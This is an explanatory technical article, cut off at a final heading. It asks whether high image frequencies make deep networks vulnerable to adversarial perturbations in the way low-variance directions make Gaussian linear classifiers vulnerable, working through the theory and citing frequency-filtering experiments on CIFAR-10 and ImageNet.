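# Do high image frequencies make deep networks vulnerable in the way low-variance directions make Gaussian classifiers vulnerable?

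## How does a direction of small variance make a linear classifier vulnerable?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. In image classification, the change is often too small for a person to notice, yet a network that labelled the original photograph correctly mislabels the altered one. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) still describes such inputs as exposing "a fundamental vulnerability of deep learning systems", more than a decade after they were first reported for deep networks.

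An attacker who could change an image without limit could turn it into any other image, so researchers cap the size of the change at ε, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) sorts explanations of the effect into two groups. In the first, vulnerability is in some sense inevitable, because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or because classifiers learn from finite data. In the second, it is a defect of convolutional networks (CNNs, which scan an image with small learned filters) and of the way people train them. The explanation tested here, which we call the Gaussian account, is that the cause lies in the data. On this account, classifiers put heavy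 weight on directions in which the data barely vary, meaning that their output changes a lot per unit of movement along those directions. This weight helps accuracy, but it also lets small perturbations change the output substantially.

In images, the natural candidates for low-variance directions are high spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform, or the closely related discrete cosine transform (DCT), represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are coarse gradients across the whole picture, and high frequencies are detail that alternates from one pixel to the next. Frequency is measured relative to the image's resolution. If images vary little at high frequencies, the mechanism that makes a linear classifier fragile on Gaussian data might also make deep networks fragile on photographs. The linear case comes first because one can calculate everything in it.

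### Variance, covariance and two ways to measure distance

An image can be represented as a vector x of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each number on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair off the diagonal. The variance of the data along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. A low-variance direction is an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue. For example, when two neighbouring pixels have nearly equal brightness, their sum varies a lot from image to image, but their difference hardly varies.

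Euclidean distance ignores all this. Mahalanobis distance does not. It measures how far x lies from a mean m in units of the data's own spread:

√((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)).

A step of 0.2 is 2 standard deviations along a direction with standard deviation 0.1, but only 0.02 standard deviations along a direction with standard deviation 10. Both steps use 0.2 of an attacker's ℓ2 budget. The argument below depends on this difference.

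### The most accurate rule for two Gaussian classes

Take two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, so the two clouds have the same shape and their centres lie at +μ and −μ. Maximum likelihood assigns x to the class under which x is more probable. A Gaussian density falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance from its mean grows, so the rule compares two such distances:

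(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) − (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = 4xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The terms quadratic in x cancel because the classes share Σ, which leaves the linear rule sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) build their theory on this rule in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) note in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that no classifier can be more accurate on such data. This limit applies even to a deep network with unlimited data. If one class is more common, only an offset in the rule changes.

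Write w = Σ⁻¹μ for the weights, and choose the eigenvectors of Σ as axes, so that Σ is diagonal with variances σᵢ². Then

wᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ².

One division by σᵢ converts the coordinate xᵢ into standard deviations. The other converts the gap between the classes into the same unit, because the strength of the evidence a gap provides depends on its size relative to the spread. If two directions have equal gaps but one has a hundredth of the other's variance, it gets a hundred times the weight.

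The accuracy of the rule depends on one number, the separation D, which is the Mahalanobis distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes:

D² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = Σᵢ μᵢ²/σᵢ².

Accuracy is Φ(D), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, express this in terms of 2D, the distance between the two means, and connect it with Fisher's linear discriminant. Each direction adds μᵢ²/σᵢ² to D², so a classifier loses accuracy if it ignores any direction with a non-zero μᵢ, however little the data vary there.

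Now let an attacker add a perturbation δ. The score wᵀx changes by wᵀδ, and among all δ of ℓ2 length ε the one that points straight against w does the most harm, lowering the score of a positive example by ε‖w‖. The distance from a class mean to the decision boundary is accordingly wᵀμ/‖w‖, and accuracy under attack is

Φ((wᵀμ − ε‖w‖)/√(wᵀΣw)).

(*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, a 2019 paper with a similar two-direction example, gives this formula with the sum of absolute weights in place of ‖w‖, which applies to an ℓ∞ attack.) Random noise does far less damage. In d dimensions, a random perturbation of length ε typically shifts the score by only about ε‖w‖/√d, so a classifier can look stable under noise even when its inputs lie very close to the decision boundary.

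### A worked example

Let μ = (10, 0.2), with standard deviations 10 and 0.1. Along the first direction, the class means are 20 apart, but the classes overlap heavily because each mean is only one standard deviation from the midpoint. The classes overlap less along the second direction, where the means are only 0.4 apart but each is two standard deviations from the midpoint.

The weights are 10/10² = 0.1 for the first direction and 0.2/0.1² = 20 for the second. The squared separation is 1 + 4 = 5, so D ≈ 2.24 and clean accuracy is 98.7%. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is 5/‖w‖ ≈ 0.25, although the two means lie 20 apart. To change the prediction from a class mean, an attacker moving only along the first direction must move 50 units, compared with about 0.25 along the second.

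A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 is a twentieth of one standard deviation in the first direction, but twice the distance from the mean to the boundary. If it points directly toward the boundary, it moves the average score from +5 to −5 and reduces accuracy from 98.7% (Φ(2.24)) to 1.3% (Φ(−2.24)).

| Rule | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (0.1, 20) | 98.7% | 1.3% |
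| First direction alone | (0.1, 0) | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| Second direction alone | (0, 20) | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Best possible under attack | (0.095, 0.042) | 84.3% | 83.0% |

The last row uses Kumano's exact formula for the weights that minimise classification error under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε. These weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with ε. Adding τI has the same effect as increasing the variance of every direction by τ. At ε = 0.5 the example has τ ≈ 4.8, which is small compared with the first direction's variance of 100 but large compared with the second's 0.01, so the weight on the second direction falls from 20 to 0.042 while the weight on the first barely changes.

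Dan and colleagues derive the same optimum from the attacker's side. The attacker's best strategy is to use the allowed perturbation to move the two class means towards each other, along the directions where this reduces their separation most. In the example, a shift of about 0.2 along the second direction closes nearly the whole gap there, and the attacker uses the rest of the perturbation along the first.

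The second direction is dangerous because its gap is small in absolute terms (0.2, below the budget of 0.5) but large compared with its spread. Low variance within each class does not by itself make a direction dangerous. With μ = (10, 20) and the same standard deviations, the second weight would be 2,000, but the mean would lie about 20 units from the boundary, too far for a small attack to cross. Tanay and Griffin built an image version of this case in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The right half has no variance within a class, and a linear classifier puts all its weight there, so an attacker has to repaint half the image to fool it.

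The choice of variance therefore matters. The covariance of all inputs, ignoring class, is Σ + μμᵀ, so the variance along direction i is σᵢ² + μᵢ². If this pooled variance is small, both the spread within each class and the gap between the classes are small. The direction then makes the classifier vulnerable if the gap is still large relative to the spread; otherwise it is useless to the classifier.

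Ilyas and colleagues describe this in more general terms. They call a function of the input a feature, scale it to mean zero and variance one, and measure its usefulness by its average product with the label. A feature is useful but non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that an attack of size ε reduces the usefulness of a linear feature by ε times the norm of the weights, divided by the standard deviation of the unscaled feature. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 reduces the first coordinate's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.67 and the second's from 0.89 to −1.34.

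### Unequal variances and adversarial loss

Ilyas and colleagues also turn the mismatch between the two distances into a theorem. Their adversary shifts each input by δ so as to make it as improbable as possible under its own class, and pays a penalty, at rate C, for the size of the shift. Suppose the learner has fitted the true μ and Σ. Theorem 1 then puts the extra loss from the attack at

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

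and states that, for a fixed total variance tr(Σ) = k, this quantity is smallest when Σ = (k/d)I, with the same variance in every direction.

The printed statement sets the penalty at C·‖δ‖₂, but the proof needs a penalty on the squared length, C·‖δ‖₂². The loss grows with the square of δ's length, so under the printed penalty the adversary could gain without limit by making δ longer. The optimal shift in Appendix E of the paper, δ* = (CΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ), follows from the squared penalty. With that correction, and with C above the reciprocal of the smallest variance, the formula holds if one reads the loss as squared Mahalanobis distance, which is twice the negative log-likelihood up to a constant.

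To see why equal variances win, write the trace as a sum. Direction i contributes

(Cσᵢ²/(Cσᵢ² − 1))².

This term decreases towards 1 as the variance grows, and it is convex, so it is steep where the variance is small and flat where it is large. Moving variance from one direction to another therefore adds more loss in the direction that shrinks than it removes in the direction that grows. With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the extra loss is 6. Changing the variances to 1.4 and 0.6, which keeps the total the same, raises the extra loss to 36.4, nearly all of it from the narrower direction.

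Theorem 1 is about likelihood, though, and does not depend on μ. An input can become very improbable under its own class without becoming more probable under the other. If μ in the example changes from (10, 0.2) to (10, 0), Theorem 1 gives the same extra loss, because Σ has not changed. But the classifier now puts zero weight on the second direction, so moving an input along it cannot change the prediction, and accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 82.9% instead of 1.3%. A classifier is vulnerable along a direction only if it puts weight there. Kumano's formula is the better guide for claims about misclassification, since it contains both μ and Σ.

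Accuracy and robustness don't conflict when the variances are equal and the attacker's norm is ℓ2. Adding τ to equal variances rescales w without changing its direction, so the most accurate rule is also the most robust. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves this for balanced classes.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, vulnerability depends on how μ is spread across the coordinates, even when the covariance is the identity. Dan and colleagues compare two such problems with the same separation and a budget of 6/√d per coordinate. The attacker can erase a gap that is spread evenly over all coordinates, so no classifier does better than chance, but if the whole gap lies in one coordinate, nearly perfect robust accuracy is possible in high dimensions. For diagonal covariances, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the two optimal rules coincide only if all non-zero entries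 of μ have the same magnitude and that magnitude is at least ε. They call this condition "unimaginable to hold in practice".

They also prove a more hopeful result for small budgets, where the clean accuracy lost by using the best robust rule grows only with ε². The proof requires a budget of at most half the ℓ∞ distance from the class mean to the boundary of the most accurate rule. That limit is about 0.12 in the worked example, so the result doesn't apply at ε = 0.5, where the best robust rule loses 14 percentage points.

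### Weight that buys no accuracy

So far, all the weight on low-variance directions has improved accuracy, but it doesn't have to. If the data hardly vary along a direction, a classifier can put almost any weight there without changing its predictions on natural inputs.

Tanay and Griffin measure a linear classifier's vulnerability by the angle between its weights and those of a baseline, the rule that assigns an input to the nearer class mean. They then tilt the classifier's boundary along a direction with a variance of one millionth, compared with 1 in the perpendicular direction. Tilting it from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes 0.2% of the predictions. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) deliberately tilts a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images, by adding weight along the last principal component.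 This component should lie mostly in border pixels that no digit touches. The classifier becomes more and more vulnerable along the added direction, while its performance on ordinary digits stays the same.

Tanay and Griffin therefore separate type 1 vulnerability, which comes with a gain in accuracy, from type 2, which does not. They find both when they train support vector machines, linear classifiers that seek a wide gap between the classes, on the same 3s and 7s. As they relax the regularisation, which keeps the weights small, the weights first move away from the baseline in ways that improve test accuracy. Past an intermediate setting, the weights shift towards directions of lower variance and start to look fine-grained and noisy, and test error gets worse. This second stage is overfitting, which the Gaussian account does not describe, because in that account low-variance directions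 carry real information about the class. The perturbations that overfitting produces still resemble the high-frequency ones that fool deep networks, so we cannot tell which kind of weight a perturbation exploits by looking at it.

Richardson and Weiss provide a harder test, with images for which the best classifier is known. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to digits, then sampled 15 two-class datasets from the fitted models, so that they could compute the most accurate rule exactly. When the smallest variance is the same in every component of the mixtures, that rule is robust. When it differs strongly between the classes, the rule is fragile, because a tiny step can carry an input out of the thin cloud of one class and into the broad cloud of the other. (This can happen even where the means coincide, which is impossible when the classes share one covariance.)

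They then trained CNNs on the 15 datasets of the first, benign kind, and all 15 networks were accurate but vulnerable. On the task of telling smiling from unsmiling faces, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier was 3.14 for the optimal rule, 2.23 for a support vector machine with a radial kernel (a non-linear method), and 0.86 for the CNN. Training the CNN on up to a million images brought no significant improvement. Richardson and Weiss conclude that training is often at fault. The result shows that a network can be vulnerable when the optimal rule is not, but it does not rule out the Gaussian account for real images, because the sampled faces are somewhat blurred and may lack fine class information that photographs contain.

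### What the account implies for images

If the explanation for two Gaussian clouds also applies to photographs and deep networks, it implies the five statements below. They are inferences from the Gaussian model that no theorem covers, and some could hold while others fail.

1. High frequencies are the low-variance directions. The eigenvectors of natural-image covariance with the smallest eigenvalues should be patterns of fine detail.
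2. High frequencies separate the classes. The weight μᵢ/σᵢ² is zero where the class means coincide, so small variance alone would give an accurate classifier no reason to look there.
3. Trained networks are most sensitive there. For a given ℓ2 size, a perturbation confined to high frequencies should change predictions more easily than one confined to low frequencies.
4. The data, and not the architecture or the optimiser, put the sensitivity there. Networks of different designs should share it, and a change in the statistics of the training images should move it. Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from deliberately relabelled, perturbed images bears on this, as do the CNNs of Richardson and Weiss, which point the other way.
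5. Adversarial training, which fits a network to images perturbed during training to maximise its loss, removes the sensitivity there first. In the Gaussian model the robust rule multiplies each weight by σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + τ), and as τ grows from zero this factor falls soonest where the variance is smallest. At ε = 0.1 the worked example already loses half its weight on the second direction and practically none on the first. Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion for the covariance that a robust learner fits.

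## Are high frequencies the low-variance directions of natural images, and do they separate the classes?

In the worked example, the dangerous direction had a small variance and a class gap that was large by comparison. High frequencies in photographs can be dangerous in the same way only if images vary little along them and the classes still differ there.

### Waves as directions in image space

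Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a frequency (counted in cycles per picture along each axis), an amplitude, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The DCT uses cosines alone, so a row of d pixels becomes d real numbers. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, write coefficient k of a row x₀, …, x_{d−1} as

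x̃ₖ = √(αₖ/d) · Σⱼ xⱼ cos[(π/d)(j + ½)k],

with α₀ = 1 and αₖ = 2 for every other k. The coefficient at k = 0 is proportional to the average brightness. At k = d − 1 the cosine changes sign from each pixel to the next. For a square image X, the same matrix of cosines, C, acts on the columns and then on the rows, which gives CXCᵀ.

The rows of C are perpendicular and have length one, so the transform only changes the axes used to describe the image. By Parseval's theorem, the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values. A perturbation therefore has the same ℓ2 length whether it is computed from coefficients or pixels, and an ℓ2 limit lets an attacker move as far along a coarse gradient as along a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard.

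### Why the principal components of photographs are waves

In photographs, the brightness of neighbouring pixels has a correlation of about 0.9. If each pixel has variance 1, their scaled sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, has variance of about 1.9, and their scaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, has variance of about 0.1. The sum is the lowest frequency that a pair of pixels can represent and the difference is the highest, so even for two pixels, the low frequency has about 19 times the variance of the high one.

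The same thing happens in a long row of pixels if the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance z between them. Call it c(z). This assumption is reasonable for photographs, since a camera can point anywhere and no position in the frame is special. Now multiply the covariance matrix by a wave sin(βj + α). The result at pixel m is

Σⱼ c(j − m) sin(βj + α).

Substituting z = j − m and expanding the sine gives one sum that contains sin(βz) and another that contains cos(βz). Because c(z) = c(−z), the terms with sin(βz) cancel in pairs, which leaves

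[Σ_z c(z) cos(βz)] · sin(βm + α).

Multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix gives the same wave times the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix and the number is the variance of the data along it. By the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, that number is also the average power of the images at frequency β. The same holds for two-dimensional waves. For images of this kind, the power spectrum (average squared amplitude at each frequency) is therefore a list of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues.

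The derivation is exact only if the image wraps around at its edges, so the principal components of real photographs are only approximately waves. They are also not unique. The eigenvalue does not depend on the phase α, and waves of similar frequency but different orientation have nearly equal variances, so almost any mixture of these waves serves equally well as a set of principal components. Beyond the first few dozen, the components computed from photographs look like shapeless fine patterns and change with each new sample of images, but the frequency band they occupy is much more stable. Low variance therefore corresponds to high frequency across bands of many directions, and a single eigenvector is not very informative.

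### How steeply the variance falls

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured the spectra of six photographs of natural scenes in England and Greece, with no buildings or roads. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Field points out that we should expect this if images have the same contrast at every viewing distance. An octave is the band from f to 2f, and each octave contains four times as many waves as the one below it. If power falls as 1/f², every octave therefore has the same total energy, and zooming in or out leaves the statistics unchanged.

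Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, traces the pattern to a 1957 study of television signals by Deriugin. Ruderman's photographs of woodland in New Jersey gave an exponent of 1.81 instead of 2, over nearly two and a half orders of magnitude in frequency, and beach scenes gave about 2.3. Individual images depart further from the rule. Field mentions the night sky and a field of grass as exceptions, and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, found in a large collection that total power and its dependence on frequency vary considerably from image to image, and with orientation within one image. But the covariance matrix of a dataset averages over its images, and Ma and colleagues find the same concentration of energy at low frequencies in several common vision datasets.

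How large a difference in variance does this produce? The slowest wave in a picture, apart from its average brightness, has one cycle. The fastest along a row has one cycle for every two pixels, which makes 16 cycles in a picture 32 pixels wide (the size used in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes) and 112 cycles in one 224 pixels wide (a usual size for ImageNet, whose photographs fall into a thousand classes). The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is then 16 or 112, raised to the exponent:

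| Exponent | 32-pixel image | 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (Ruderman's woodland) | 151 | 5,100 |
| 2 (Field's approximation) | 256 | 12,544 |
| 2.3 (Ruderman's beach scenes) | 588 | 52,000 |

Diagonal waves reach frequencies √2 times higher, which doubles the ratios in the middle row. The two directions in the worked example had variances of 100 and 0.01, a ratio of 10,000. The ratio is about the same for photographs at ImageNet's usual size and much smaller for CIFAR-10 images. If the Gaussian account were a complete explanation and the class gaps were similar in the two datasets, the preference for high frequencies should be stronger on ImageNet.

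### Where low variance and high frequency come apart

The derivation assumed that image statistics are the same at every position. MNIST violates this assumption, since its lowest-variance directions lie in the border pixels that no digit touches. A single pixel's Fourier transform has equal amplitude at all frequencies, so it is not a high frequency. Few other standard datasets contain pixels that never change. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin took a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and made its first layer respond strongly to the 32 directions of lowest variance. The perturbations that then fooled the network were small, fine-grained patterns, as the derivation predicts.

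Which structures count as high-frequency also depends on an image's resolution. The highest-frequency wave in a CIFAR-10 image repeats 16 times across the picture's width. In a 224-pixel image, a wave that repeats 16 times spans 14 pixels per cycle and is only a seventh of the way up the frequency range. In pictures of a dog, the highest frequencies may be the outline of an ear in the small image and single hairs in the large one. A result about high frequencies on CIFAR-10 can therefore concern structures that count as low or middle frequencies on ImageNet. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) accordingly uses "high" and "low" only relative to the spectrum of natural images.

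### The usefulness of a single wave

Goh's short article, which the previous section used for its formula, also measures on real images how useful each principal component is. For a linear feature with weights a, the usefulness that remains under attack is

E[y f(x)] − ε ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖_Σ.

The expectation is the feature's correlation with the label, and ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa) is the feature's standard deviation before scaling. The dual norm ‖a‖∗ is the most that a perturbation of size one can change aᵀx. It equals the Euclidean length of a for an ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the absolute values of a's entries for an ℓ∞ attacker.

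Goh used the singular vectors of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs as features. These are the principal components, so each has length one, and its penalty under an ℓ2 attack is ε divided by its standard deviation. If power falls as 1/f², that penalty is 16 times larger at the highest frequency of a 32-pixel row than at the lowest. The ordering is similar under an ℓ∞ attack, because the absolute weights of a wave add up to roughly the same total at every frequency. Goh plotted each feature's correlation with the label against its standard deviation and found that the high-frequency features were both less robust and less useful. Useful but non-robust features, the kind that Ilyas and colleagues had proposed, were "conspicuously absent" from the plot.

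A classifier can use many principal components together, so this is weaker evidence against the Gaussian account than it seems. Goh gives two ways to build a useful non-robust feature from them.

One is to add many weak features together. Goh takes all the components below some level of robustness, gives each the sign of its correlation with the label, and sums them. Suppose that 400 uncorrelated components have equal standard deviations and a usefulness of 0.02 each. Their contributions to the correlation add up to 400 × 0.02 = 8, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of √400 = 20, so the combined feature has a usefulness of 8/20 = 0.4, twenty times that of each component. Its penalty under an ℓ2 attack is the same as for each component alone, so it is no more robust.

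The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Suppose the useful feature has a standard deviation of 10 and a usefulness of 0.7, and the useless one has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the useless feature gets 50 times the weight, the mixture still has a usefulness of 0.63, but an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 reduces it to −1.61. The same attack reduces the usefulness of the useful feature alone only to 0.65. The mixture meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature, although its non-robust part contains no information about the class. Goh calls this a flaw in the definition.

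In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. In that experiment, they perturbed images towards another class and relabelled them with that class. If networks relied only on mixtures, the perturbation would flip the useless part and leave the useful part pointing to the original class. A network trained on the new labels would then learn the useful part backwards and fail on ordinary test images, but theirs succeeded. The sum of many weak features matters more here than mixtures do, because photographs have far more high-frequency directions than low-frequency ones.

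One can work out how fast usefulness may fall before that advantage disappears. Under 1/f² power, going up one octave quadruples the number of waves and halves the standard deviation of each. Suppose it also multiplies the usefulness of a single wave by r. The Gaussian account's weight μᵢ/σᵢ² is roughly a wave's usefulness divided by its standard deviation, so each weight changes by a factor of 2r. Two quantities follow for the octave as a whole:

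- Its contribution to the squared separation D², which determines accuracy, changes by a factor of 4r².
- The length of its weight vector, which determines how far an attacker confined to that octave can move the score, changes by a factor of 4r.

With r = 0.4, each octave adds 36% less to D² than the octave below it, but a perturbation of the same ℓ2 size moves the score 60% further. High frequencies can therefore hold less class information than low ones and still be where the most accurate linear classifier is most vulnerable, as long as r stays above a quarter. Goh's plot shows that r is below one for trucks and frogs, which is compatible with the Gaussian account. A slope steep enough to put r below a quarter would contradict it.

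### Class differences that averages do not contain

The assumption that makes waves the principal components also undermines this calculation. If shifting a picture never changed its probability within a class, the average picture of every class would be a single uniform colour. The class means would then differ only at frequency zero, and a linear rule could use only average brightness and colour. In real datasets the means also differ at other frequencies, partly because photographers centre their subjects, which is presumably why Goh's components correlate with the label at all. But much of the difference between pictures of frogs and trucks must lie in something other than the class means.

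One candidate is the amount of fine detail. Fur has more of it than painted metal, whatever the position of the animal. A Gaussian model can represent this if each class has its own covariance, and the best rule then compares energies. For a wave with variance σ₊² in one class and σ₋² in the other, and zero mean in both, the log-likelihood ratio contains the term

½ x² (1/σ₋² − 1/σ₊²).

Its slope is x(1/σ₋² − 1/σ₊²). A typical x is about as large as the standard deviation, so if the ratio of the two variances is the same at all frequencies, the slope is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. Under 1/f² power, this makes the slope proportional to frequency. The mechanism of the Gaussian account therefore still works when the two classes have the same mean. Richardson and Weiss found that the most accurate rule can be fragile in this same situation.

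Another candidate is the alignment of phases, which turns waves into edges and lies outside any Gaussian model. A power spectrum leaves out the phases, yet if one combines the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, the result usually looks more like the photograph that supplied the phases. Ruderman also found direct evidence that images are not Gaussian. Brightness values had far more extreme deviations than a bell curve allows, even after averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, which would have made independent values Gaussian. So we can't tell from the spectrum alone how well high frequencies separate the classes. A trained network's accuracy on filtered images gives a lower limit, because those images must contain the information the network used.

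### What networks can classify from each band

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies left, even though the images looked like simple globs of colour. It was about 50% with only high frequencies left, although those images were nearly invisible to people. Guessing among the thousand classes gives 0.1%. High frequencies in ImageNet therefore carry a lot of class information that generalizes to new images.

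Most of the class information in high frequencies duplicates what coarser structure already provides. In the same work, a network that saw only the lowest 45 by 45 block of an ImageNet picture's frequencies reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a network that saw unfiltered pictures. That block contains 4% of the waves and, by Field's rule of equal energy per octave, about two-thirds of the variance. On CIFAR-10, a network restricted to the lowest 22% of the waves reached 92.4%, compared with 96.3% without filtering.

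Such a small gain is consistent with the Gaussian account. In the worked example, using both directions instead of the better one raised accuracy by only one percentage point, because each direction's evidence adds to D², but accuracy levels off as D² grows. Training for accuracy still favors using the weaker evidence, and where that evidence lies along low-variance directions, using it makes the classifier vulnerable while raising accuracy by only a few points.

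Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) propose in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks exploit fine detail that people cannot see. They split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius r in the Fourier plane. They show eight test images that a network classifies correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part, but wrongly from the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. They selected these eight, so the examples establish that this happens but not how often. They also argue that such images force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since a network that needs the fine detail to be right will fail once someone removes it. That argument applies only when the attacker's budget exceeds the size of the whole high-frequency part.

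Their systematic test gives a different impression. They trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on one part of the spectrum only, and tested it on the original images:

| Cut-off r | Trained on frequencies up to r | Trained on frequencies above r |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Every network reached at least 93% accuracy on its own training images. Yet at cut-offs of 8 and above, those trained on high frequencies did little or no better on test images than the 10% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise much better. They suggest this is because people labelled the images, and people see the low frequencies. They also find that a network learns the coarse structure first, and classifies about 40% of the heavily blurred training images (r = 4) correctly after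 a single pass through the data. A network trained on shuffled labels hardly learns to classify those blurred images.

The right-hand column understates the information in high frequencies. Wang and colleagues rescaled the filtered images to the normal pixel range before training, which amplified the fine detail. The test images contained that detail at its natural, faint strength, along with coarse structure that was absent from the training images. Yin and colleagues measured the information in the band more fairly by testing on images filtered like the training set. They got about 50% accuracy on a problem with a hundred times as many classes.

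An experiment in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) avoids the problem of a missing band in another way, by replacing each image's filtered-out band with the same band from another training image, chosen at random. The pictures keep a natural spectrum, but only one band agrees with the label. The experiment uses STL10, a set of photographs with few labelled examples, and splits the spectrum at 0.3 of its range. A ResNet-18 reached high training accuracy with either band. It generalised poorly to new images with the high band alone, but generalised better and was more robust with the low band. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion for small datasets. It doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, because a network may need many examples to learn which of thousands of fine patterns matter.

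### Differences between datasets

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) used the same procedure to compare datasets. They numbered frequencies from 0 to 63, as in the standard 8-by-8 DCT block, and divided them into four bands. They trained each network with a random share of one band set to zero, then tested it on ordinary images. Using nine shares for each band required 36 networks per dataset.

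Hiding 90% of the lowest band, the coarsest quarter of the frequencies, reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, about 10% on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and about 35% on ImageNet. Hiding most of the highest band, the finest quarter, made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. So a network learning ImageNet depends heavily on the coarsest quarter and can do without the finest, while a network learning CIFAR-10 does almost as well with most of the coarsest quarter hidden and makes some use of the finest.

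Variance alone would suggest the opposite, since the ratio of variances is more extreme in ImageNet's larger images. A classifier puts weight on a high frequency only if it carries class information as well as having low variance, and the finest waves of a large photograph may carry very little. Part of the difference could also come from how Maiya and colleagues number frequencies. An 8-pixel block covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only a twenty-eighth of a 224-pixel one. In the larger image, the lowest band contains everything coarser than the block, including the object's overall shape, so hiding it removes more octaves. Maiya and colleagues also hid the frequencies at random, so the network still received a tenth of the band. The 2% loss on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that a network can manage with little exposure to coarse structure. It doesn't show that coarse structure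 is uninformative, which would contradict the left-hand column of Wang and colleagues' results.

How much high frequencies help separate the classes depends on the task as well as the resolution. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports filtering experiments on fine-grained classification, where the classes are close variants of one another, with images of 518 by 518 pixels. Accuracy collapsed under strong low-pass filtering, which blurs the picture, but declined only gradually under high-pass filtering with the same kernel sizes. The paper concludes that high frequencies matter far more for fine-grained classification than for telling ordinary objects apart.

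Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, give the most detailed recent measurements. They applied the DCT to the whole image, removed frequencies one diagonal at a time, and trained a new network at each step. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 drew most of its accuracy from the lower end of the spectrum, but removing a few of the lowest frequencies from both training and test images changed accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. On datasets in which texture defines the class, such as tissue samples, textiles and types of ground, removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%. Other architectures and optimisers gave similar results.

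Şirin and colleagues infer that high frequencies predict the class better in these datasets. Their results complicate this a little, because removing high or middle frequencies did not reduce accuracy much either, so the bands must share some information about the class. The networks' behavior on the full spectrum is harder to reconcile with the Gaussian account. They based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, which Şirin and colleagues identify with shading and camera effects, and did worse than networks that never received those frequencies. The most accurate rule for two Gaussian classes can never gain from losing an input, because every direction adds to D² or leaves it unchanged. So on these datasets the networks put too little weight on informative low-variance directions, whereas the Gaussian account explains vulnerability by the large weight that the most accurate rule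 puts on them.

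## To which frequencies are standardly trained networks most sensitive?

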